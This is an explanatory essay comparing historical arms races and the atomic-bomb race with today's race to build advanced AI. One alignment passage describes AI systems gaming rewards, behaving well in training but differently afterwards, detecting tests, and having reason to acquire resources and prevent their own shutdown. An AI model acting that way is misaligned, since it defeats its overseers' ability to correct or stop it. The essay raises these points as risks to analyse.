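# From military arms races to the race to build advanced AI first

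## What arms races are and how a race to be first differs

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military power in response to each other. Britain and Germany competed in battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Since the mid-2010s many officials and analysts have applied the phrase to artificial intelligence (AI). At first they meant AI in weapons, and later a wider contest, mainly between the United States and China, to build the most advanced AI systems. Much of the writing on this contest is based on the worry that rivals in a hurry have reasons to cut safety work, and that an accident with a powerful enough AI system could hurt the winner as badly as the loser.

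The economist Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, defines arms races as enduring rivalries between pairs of hostile powers that lead both to compete in acquiring military capability. The term dates from the nineteenth century, and many people blamed an arms race for the First World War. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, wrote afterwards that "Great armaments lead inevitably to war". There are too few cases to prove him right. *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, by the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson (1951), counted only three great arms races up to that date, which he thought were too few for reliable statistics. Two had ended in war and the third was still going on.

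### The security dilemma

Two states can arm against each other even when neither wants a war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), gives the standard explanation. No authority above states can enforce their promises, so each must protect itself, and many of the things that protect one state threaten its neighbours. Jervis points out that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars. But a state that builds a navy to keep its shipping lanes open can also use it to raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade.

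In a security dilemma, what one state does to make itself safer makes its rival less safe. The rival responds, and the first state has spent its money without gaining the safety it wanted. Before 1914, Britain and Germany each saw half of this dilemma, the threat from the other's fleet. Grey told King Edward VII that if the German fleet ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. The Germans knew that their colonies and merchant ships were vulnerable to the British fleet in any quarrel.

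Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a dollar spent on defence more than offsets a dollar spent on attacking forces, a state can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival can answer that with one smaller still, and the exchange dies out. If attack has the advantage, both sides buy forces that can strike, and neither can safely wait for clear evidence of what the other is building.

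The other condition is whether offensive and defensive measures look different. If they look alike, a peaceful state buys the same weapons as a state planning a conquest, and other states can't infer its intentions from them. If they differ, a peaceful state can buy defensive weapons, and others can recognize an aggressor by its offensive ones. Jervis compared two kinds of missile from his own day. A land-based missile could destroy an enemy missile on the ground as well as retaliate against a city, so every new one reduced the other side's security. Submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were no use for finding other submarines, so one side could add more of them without giving the other a military reason to respond.

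The security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell an attacking posture from a defending one. Peaceful states then behave like aggressors, because striking first is the best way to keep what they have. Europe before 1914 came close to this, largely because its leaders mistakenly believed that a quick offensive would win. When war came, trenches and machine guns favoured the defence. The dilemma is milder when the postures look alike but defence is stronger, and Jervis thought that this described most of history.

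AI fits the look-alike condition rather well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI can improve a country's cyber defences and is also a potent tool for breaking through another's. AI capability is much harder to measure than planes and missiles, which can be counted, so two rivals looking at the same evidence may disagree about who is ahead. Whether AI favours attackers is still in dispute.

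### Richardson's equations

Richardson, a Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to put the cycle of action and reaction into mathematics. Let x and y be the levels of arms of two countries. His model describes how fast each level changes over time, t:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of the first equation is the rate at which the first country adds to its arms. That rate rises with the rival's arms, y, and the constant k measures how strongly the country reacts to them. The rate falls with the country's own arms, x, because arms are expensive and people tire of paying for them. The constant a measures this fatigue. The last term, g, stands for grievance. Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova (2025), in *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*, describe a positive g as ill will or distrust that would persist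 even if spending on arms dropped to zero, and a negative g as good will. In the second equation, l, b and h are the corresponding terms for the other country.

Suppose two countries each have a mild grievance (g = h = 1) and fatigue outweighs reaction (k = l = 1 and a = b = 2). Because the countries are identical and both start with no arms, x and y stay equal, and each equation reduces to dx/dt = 1 − x. Arms grow at a rate of 1 at the start, slow to a rate of 0.5 when they reach 0.5, and level off at x = y = 1. If the countries had started above 1, they would have cut their arms back to that level.

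If both countries are more nervous, with k = l = 3 and everything else unchanged, the equation becomes dx/dt = 1 + x. Arms now grow faster as the stock gets larger, at a rate of 2 when x is 1 and 4 when x is 3, and there is no level at which they stop growing.

The general rule is that arms settle if ab is greater than kl and run away from their balancing point if ab is less than kl. In the first example ab is 4 and kl is 1; in the second ab is 4 and kl is 9. When ab and kl differ, the balancing point lies at

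x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

which gives 3/3 = 1 for the calm pair. For the nervous pair it gives 5/(−5) = −1, a quantity of arms that no country can hold.

Grievances affect where the balancing point lies, but not whether arms settle there. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* highlight the case where the nervous pair feel good will instead of grievance, with g = h = −1. The equation becomes dx/dt = x − 1. If both countries start below 1, they disarm, but if both start above 1, their arms grow without limit, even though neither bears the other any malice. This result agrees with Jervis's argument, and Richardson himself suspected that much of what people condemn as aggressive intent "is really only defensiveness".

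Richardson's model is useful for seeing how reaction and restraint combine, but it is a poor tool for forecasting. Richardson tested it on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. The equations imply that the yearly increase should rise in a straight line with the total, and it did so almost perfectly, though on only four data points. Smith explains that this is weak evidence for the model, because pressure from each country's own arms industry could produce the same accelerating growth without any reaction to a rival. Most surveys of later work find limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down at about the time both went nuclear. Richardson himself called the treatment a caricature, and elsewhere he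 wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### A race with a finish

Richardson's equations have no value of x at which the first country has won and the race ends. Smith cites the historian Joseph Maiolo's remark that the sporting metaphor is misleading, because athletic races have clear start and finish lines and arms races do not. A country that is five battleships behind can build five more, and each one adds to its strength.

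A race to be first is a competition to reach a particular technology before a rival does, in which each side's gain depends on who gets there first. The Allied effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany began as such a race. The first-mover advantage is how much more a side gains by arriving first than by arriving second. It is called a decisive advantage when it is large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

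Delay can do more harm in a race to be first than in a build-up of weapons. In a build-up, a state that spends an extra six months testing a new ship gets the ship six months late. In a race to be first, the same delay may let a rival take the whole prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from the premise that firms, laboratories or states may benefit from being first, but that the same incentive pushes them to accept more risk.

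In an arms race a state mainly fears the other side's weapons, but in a race to be first it may also have to fear the technology itself, including the version in its own laboratory. A large enough accident would harm both competitors, whichever of them caused it. This risk is central to Rendall and colleagues' case against racing. They argue that at most one party can win, while everyone would lose if humans lost control of AI.

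Real contests can have features of both kinds, and it is debatable whether AI has a finish line. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, is quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* as saying that "no one knows where the finish line is". A commentary from CEPA, a foreign-policy institute in Washington, objects that AI is not a weapon and raises the question of how anyone would measure who is ahead. The Bennett School (2026), a public-policy school at Cambridge, groups AI with electricity and telecommunications. A country that comes second to such a technology can still gain a great deal from it. Those who do see a finish line usually place it at one of two thresholds.

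Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Definitions vary in strictness, and Rendall and colleagues require AGI to match the most competent humans. Narrow AI, by contrast, works only in a particular domain, such as playing chess or reading X-rays.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. Either threshold could count as a finish line because AI can help with AI research. Better systems could design still better ones, in a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion, and a lead of a few months might then grow until no rival could catch up. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change the balance of power, and that spies could make any lead short-lived.

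Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. It is hard partly because of how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a central method, the developer rewards the system for good behaviour, but the reward only approximates what the developer wants, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect it. The reward also shapes what a system does without revealing why, so a system with the wrong goal may behave well throughout training and differently afterwards. The most advanced systems can often detect when someone is testing them.

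Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose goals differ from theirs. The system need not be malicious. Having more resources helps with almost any goal and being shut down gets in the way, so a sufficiently capable system would have reason to acquire resources and prevent its own shutdown. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large risk to humanity's existence or that they pose none.

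### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, can help show whether rivals could agree to slow down. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose to hold back or to race. Each cell in the tables below shows A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither state can gain by changing only its own choice.

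The first game is the prisoner's dilemma, which Smith names alongside Richardson's equations as one of the two main models of arms races.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 for holding back and 3 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for holding back and 1 for racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had held back. Both racing is the only Nash equilibrium, and a promise to hold back does not help, since each side would gain by breaking it.

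In the trust game, or stag hunt, the two highest payoffs are swapped, so mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and racing alone is worth 2.

| Trust game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The older name, the stag hunt, comes from a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In this game both states like mutual restraint best, and it is a Nash equilibrium because a state that races while the other holds back lowers its own payoff from 3 to 2. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, since a state that holds back alone drops from 1 to 0. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

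Suppose A puts the chance that B will hold back at p. Holding back is then worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A does better by holding back if p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 2p for holding back and 1 + 2p for racing, so A does better by racing however much it trusts B.

Jervis thought that the fear of holding back alone, which has a payoff of 0 in both tables, contributes most to the security dilemma. If that payoff is raised to 0.5 in the trust game, A needs only a one-in-three chance that B will hold back to justify doing the same. American officials disagreed about how bad this outcome would be when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters believed that catastrophe was all but certain if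 the Soviet Union got the weapon first.

It is easy to misidentify the game by leaving out one of the four possible outcomes. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author worked out what would follow if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he recommended building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would. The two games differ only in how mutual restraint compares with racing alone, so readers could not tell from his list which one Britain was playing.

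Repetition can make cooperation possible even in the prisoner's dilemma. If the game continues indefinitely, a state that cheats can expect its rival to retaliate in later rounds, so restraint may be the better choice. Arms races often meet this condition because states keep setting new military budgets. A race to be first may not meet it if the winner gains such a large advantage that there is no second round.

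### Who is competing

The tables treat each state as a single player with a single set of payoffs, but the AI race has at least two layers of competitors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) divides it into a military race between states and a corporate race between companies. Private companies build most of the leading systems that governments hope to benefit from.

States want more than security. PEASEC, a German research group on technology and peace, found in a 2025 article on AI competition that economic and security interests mix with a desire for status. Companies need customers and investors, and the rival that worries them most may be in the same city. A chipmaker gains from selling to both sides of a contest that its own government wants to win. The US government also has mixed motives. It has allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to ship its H200 chip to China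 under certain conditions, and Rendall and colleagues read this as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

Companies can also shape what governments believe about the race. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying behind talk of a race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. Some of these companies may sincerely believe what they say, but the belief may also serve their interest in lighter regulation.

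The difference between the race among countries and the race among companies also matters for safety. A government whose country is comfortably ahead could give up part of that lead to be more cautious. But a company in that country may be only weeks ahead of a domestic competitor, and it can lose customers to that competitor if it delays a product for more testing.

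## The race for the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

The making of the atomic bomb is the clearest historical case of a race to be first. The scientists who proposed it feared they would lose the war if Germany built one first. But by the time the American effort reached full speed, Germany had stopped competing.

### From a letter to a crash programme

In the winter of 1938 to 1939, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, with help from the exiled physicist Lise Meitner, discovered that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would turn the discovery into a weapon.

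The physicist Leo Szilard worked with Albert Einstein on a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939. According to the Library of Congress (2020), they warned him that the United States lacked good uranium ore, asked for an official contact between the government and the physicists, and indirectly asked for money. Their evidence about Germany was thin. Einstein (1939) mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that a senior official's son worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. Roosevelt did not receive the letter until October, and the government spent little on the work at first.

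The stronger push came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out in a few days how a bomb could function. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily, but a lump of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode. A British committee code-named MAUD took up the idea. Its members wrote in their 1941 report (reprinted on the Nuclear Museum's *MAUD report* page) that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief". They now thought about ten kilograms would be enough and a bomb could be ready in roughly two years.

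American scientists checked the British results, and the National Academy of Sciences (1941) advised Roosevelt that November that fission might come to dominate warfare within a few years. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence from Germany. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own. This assumption made the Americans more afraid as their own work progressed, because each sign that a bomb was feasible also suggested that Germany could build one.

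The army set up the Manhattan Project that August. It cost about $2 billion, and its workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944.

### Germany's decision in 1942

In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, the German authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The army office in charge of the uranium project concluded that the work would not produce a bomb in time, and handed the project to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, and other physicists met Albert Speer, the minister for armaments, and told him that a bomb was possible in principle but not in the time available. According to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, the meeting only confirmed a decision that the army had already made. Compton wrote his alarmed memorandum that June.

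The Germans also thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans would succeed, so they saw little danger in holding back. According to the historian Mark Walker, Heisenberg still persuaded German leaders to keep paying for research by arguing that the Americans were probably working on the same thing. In Wellerstein's judgement, Compton's fears were sincere, but they also helped him get the bigger programme he wanted.

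Historians disagree about whether Germany was ever in the race. Walker considers the two programmes comparable until the summer of 1942 and believes that the German scientists did what they could with what they had. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, reply that the German bomb programme never started. Nobody in Germany produced an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, and the project did no work on how fast neutrons split uranium-235, the process that makes a bomb explode. Recordings that British intelligence made of captured German physicists in August 1945 support them on this point. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) recounts that when news of Hiroshima arrived, Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed.

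Both camps agree that Germany never built the industry needed to make a bomb. Popp and colleagues put the German nuclear budget at about 10 million marks and estimate that spending a mark burdened the German economy about as much as spending a dollar burdened the American one. By that measure, the American effort was 200 times larger.

This doesn't make the original American decision foolish. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have had a few bombs by 1944 if it had begun an all-out programme by about mid-1940. The bombs would have used plutonium, which forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. The chance was small, but in 1940 nobody in London or Washington could rule it out.

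### Why the Americans could not know

Germany had no reason to announce that it had given up on a bomb, and a decision not to build something leaves little for a spy to find. Some of the evidence was also misleading. For example, Germany was stockpiling heavy water, and the New York Review of Books notes that the only use anyone could think of for it was a uranium chain reaction. The German physicists did want it for a reactor, but as a research project.

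Some of the evidence about Germany was reassuring. German physicists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, which they would hardly have had time to do if they had been working flat out on a secret bomb. Peierls read the first few years of these papers and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. By the end of 1943 British intelligence agreed. But an enemy could have planted such evidence. In March 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists were designing the bomb, examined a new German paper that appeared to show how far behind the Germans were. He warned that the ignorance in it might be feigned.

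A simple calculation shows why reassurance came slowly. Let p be the chance that Germany has a bomb project, and m the chance that a search would miss a real one. After a search finds nothing, the chance becomes

pm/(pm + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Germany is working on a bomb, and that a search would miss such work half the time. A search that finds nothing lowers the chance to 33%, a second lowers it to 20% and a third to 11%. But if Germany were hiding its work so well that nine searches in ten would miss it, the first search that found nothing would lower the chance only from 50% to 47%.

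General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the British in January 1944 that a German bomb seemed unlikely, but that he could not accept this as final while "definite possibilities" remained. No number of searches that found nothing could have met that standard. Groves feared a German bomb so much that, as Wellerstein observes, the mere possibility of one could justify nearly anything.

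To settle the question, Groves sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies. Its first phase, in Italy, was inconclusive. In November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg, where its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, found correspondence with Heisenberg among the papers of captured scientists. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves appears not to have been fully convinced until spring 1945, when the Allies had seized the German laboratories and their staff.

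### The race without a rival

Well before Strasbourg, American leaders had become less sure that they were in a race. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was telling them that there had been a serious race early in the effort. The project didn't slow down, and two of the three reactors that made plutonium for the bombs started up after Goudsmit had reported his finding.

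By then the project had several reasons to continue that had nothing to do with Germany. One was its size, and Popp and colleagues write that by 1944 its momentum was immense. Another was the war with Japan. Planners had considered a Japanese target long before they stopped worrying about Germany. IEER's *Always the Target* quotes Groves's summary of a May 1943 meeting, which records a general preference for dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, because the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Many scientists nevertheless experienced 1944 as a switch of target from Germany to Japan. Stimson later said that he had never heard the president or any other responsible official suggest that the bomb should not be used.

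Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because the race was over. He had joined to deter Hitler. In March 1944, by his account, Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he wrote that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

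*Rotblat Account* also gives others' reasons for staying. The reason Rotblat heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the Pacific. A few agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers, and the majority were content to let others decide. Security officers forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so they could not debate his reasons. He published this account only in 1985, and Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the full story of his leaving is more complicated.

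*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Manhattan Project and a later missile scare, describes both as sprints based on a mistake. That description fits 1944 better than 1940, when it was reasonable to fear a German bomb. Einstein did not make this distinction when he looked back, and said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger".

The Manhattan Project shows that a country can race against a rival that has dropped out, and that it may keep going after it finds out. One case can't show how often this happens. People remember this one partly because the mistake about Germany was so large, and the war with Japan gave the project's leaders an unusually easy reason to continue.

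### Would the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 a small group of physicists at Berkeley discussed a danger that came from the bomb itself rather than from a rival. Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

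Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did the calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he told the journalist John Horgan in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. At Los Alamos, Teller asked Emil Konopinski to study the question more thoroughly, and in August 1946 Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in report LA-602.

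They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they move through hot air, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The safety factor is

S = energy lost per second / energy gained per second

As long as S is greater than 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, so the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately assumed that they fuse very easily. Even then, S stayed above 1 at every temperature, although the margin narrowed as the air got hotter. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* explains that no bomb could create the conditions for such a fire.

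The explosion would also have to be very large. In a small ball of hot air, the particles from each reaction would escape before they could keep the reaction going, so the physicists considered a ball 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air to the most dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6.3 kilograms of plutonium. The physicists still recommended more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

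The first atomic test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the report came out thirteen months later. Bethe insisted the matter was clear before the test. But Compton had not seen Bethe's calculations, and Bethe thought Compton remained worried.

A much-repeated figure for the risk of ignition also comes from Compton, in an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of ignition was below three in a million. Horgan reports instead that Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. That figure is about nine times smaller, and it is an estimate of the danger rather than a limit on how much danger to accept. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood"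 Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition. Soon after the war, he had been a little more guarded, telling a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. The threshold is poor evidence of how the project made decisions, because its only basis is an interview given fourteen years after the event.

Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. If Compton did say this, he considered an accident that kills everyone worse than losing the war. Rendall and colleagues rank the dangers of an AI race the same way.

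The physicists took the danger seriously, even in the middle of a war. But the calculation needed only a few theorists, and the result allowed the project to continue. They never had to choose between a real risk of catastrophe and a year's delay, so we can't tell from this episode what they would have done.

### The accidents of 1945 and 1946

Two scientists at Los Alamos died from radiation accidents while testing how close a plutonium core was to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy bricks around a core to reflect neutrons back into it when he dropped one on top. The core gave off a burst of radiation, and he died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was lowering a metal shell over the same core, using only a screwdriver to keep a gap open. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

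The race probably did not cause either accident directly, because both happened after Japan had announced its surrender. Daghlian's came six days after the announcement, and Slotin's came nine months later. Daghlian was working alone at night, against the rules, and Slotin had left out the spacers that would have held the shell up. The war may still have contributed indirectly, since the laboratory had got used to doing these experiments by hand when time was short. The laboratory moved them to remote control after Slotin died.

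Haste affected how much the project tested. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves planned to use the first uranium bomb without a full-scale trial, which he thought unnecessary. By mid-August 1945 the project had made only enough uranium-235 for one such bomb, so a trial would have used up the weapon. Skipping the trial meant the bomb might fail, which put the mission at risk more than the people who built it. Groves worried that the Nazis would go further, using forced labour and ignoring safety precautions to produce bombs faster.

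### The Franck Report

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, tried to anticipate what would follow the war. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) told the government that fear of a German bomb had been the scientists' compelling reason for working so fast. With Germany defeated, the report opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the weapon to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

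Franck and colleagues expected an arms race to begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" unless countries reached an agreement. Secrecy would not prevent it, because the basic physics was common knowledge and Soviet scientists had understood its importance since 1940. Having more bombs would not make the United States safe either, because a country that feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first, and cities would be easy targets. They therefore did not believe that being first would give the United States a lasting decisive advantage.

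The Franck Report argued that every country had reason to dread nuclear war, and that only a lack of mutual trust stood in the way of an agreement. In the terms used earlier, this describes a trust game, though others might have seen a prisoner's dilemma. Using the bomb without warning would damage trust just when the United States needed it to negotiate international control. For readers who considered an agreement hopeless, the report added that if a race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start and use the time to extend its lead, which meant not revealing that the bomb worked.

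The government went ahead, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. Franck and colleagues had estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

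## The nuclear arms race after 1945 and its likeness to competition in AI

The United States won the race to build the atomic bomb, but it was the only country with the weapon for just four years. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, neither country could still win by being first, yet both kept building nuclear weapons. The contest had become an arms race of the kind Richardson described, with no set point at which one side would win.

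President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Within weeks his advisers were debating whether to enter a second race, this time for a much larger bomb.

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, which American officials called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap and designers can keep adding it, so the only limit on the explosion is the size of bomb a plane or ship can carry. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb.

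Oppenheimer chaired the advisers' meeting, and none of them endorsed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But its members expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones to devastate hundreds of square miles, and they thought that using it would kill vast numbers of civilians. They were also unsure whether it would be cheaper than atomic bombs for the damage it did.

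The members disagreed about what to promise. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They argued that American work on it would not deter a Soviet effort, and that if the Soviet Union ever used such a bomb, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join in a pledge. A country could be sure a design worked only by exploding it, and they thought existing instruments would probably detect a country nearing a test, even without inspectors.

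Fermi and Rabi proposed the kind of bargain that can hold in a trust game, with a way to notice if the other side broke it. Neither group wanted to stop the build-up of atomic bombs. In the same report, the committee urged the Commission to study building more plants and to intensify work on battlefield atomic weapons.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, disagreed with the scientists. According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, they were certain that the Soviet Union would pursue the hydrogen bomb and argued that the United States should get it first. They also thought that holding back could look like weakness.

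Truman had asked three officials to advise him on whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed it, the Secretary of Defense favoured it, and the Secretary of State was undecided. By the time they met him on 31 January 1950, he had already read the Joint Chiefs' recommendation and made up his mind. A history on the Oxford University Press blog recounts that he asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?", and Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes.

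In public, Truman said only that he had told the Commission to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books. On the day of the January decision, he had also ordered a review of American strategy, which led to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. The officials who recommended the review had asked whether going ahead with the bomb would prejudge the larger decisions, but Truman went ahead without waiting for an answer.

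The Joint Chiefs were right about Soviet intentions. According to the biographical site sakharov.space, the Soviet Union first assigned a group to design a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, well before Truman's decision. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. The committee's majority had doubted that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade.

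Even so, Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. Whether he is right depends mostly on the committee's claim about reprisals. If atomic bombs were enough to deter a country with hydrogen bombs, the United States would have lost little by coming second.

### The growth of the stockpiles

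Both countries kept adding weapons for decades. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads at the end of fiscal year 1967, according to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. By then the United States had cut its own stockpile by a quarter, and most of the world's warheads were Soviet.

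Most of the reductions since then took place in the 1990s. At the start of 2026, nine countries held about 12,187 warheads. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling weapons they have already retired. The number available for military use, about 9,745, is rising again. These counts are a rough guide to strength. Kristensen and colleagues warn against comparing today's arsenals with those of the 1950s because modern weapons are far more capable.

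### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies reported that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might be a crash programme. Politicians and journalists began to warn of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that would soon leave American bombers open to a surprise attack.

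*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history that was secret until 2011, compares the forecasts the agencies adopted in February 1960 with the numbers analysts established later in the decade.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
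| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies expected the Soviet Union to have at least 35 times as many launchers in mid-1961 as it actually had. As with Germany's heavy water, the obvious explanation of real evidence was wrong. The Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and analysts took this to mean that it would deploy the missile widely. But Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and concentrate on a smaller successor, because the SS-6's fuel could not stay in the missile for long and each site needed enormous support facilities.

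To estimate missile numbers from tests, the analysts based the low end of the joint forecast on the output of one missile factory and the high end on two. Earlier forecasts had given the number of missiles the Soviet Union could deploy, which many listeners took as the number it would deploy. In January 1960 the new Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, announced a switch to probable numbers and said that there was no missile gap. Senators summoned Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, and demanded to know why the measure had changed.

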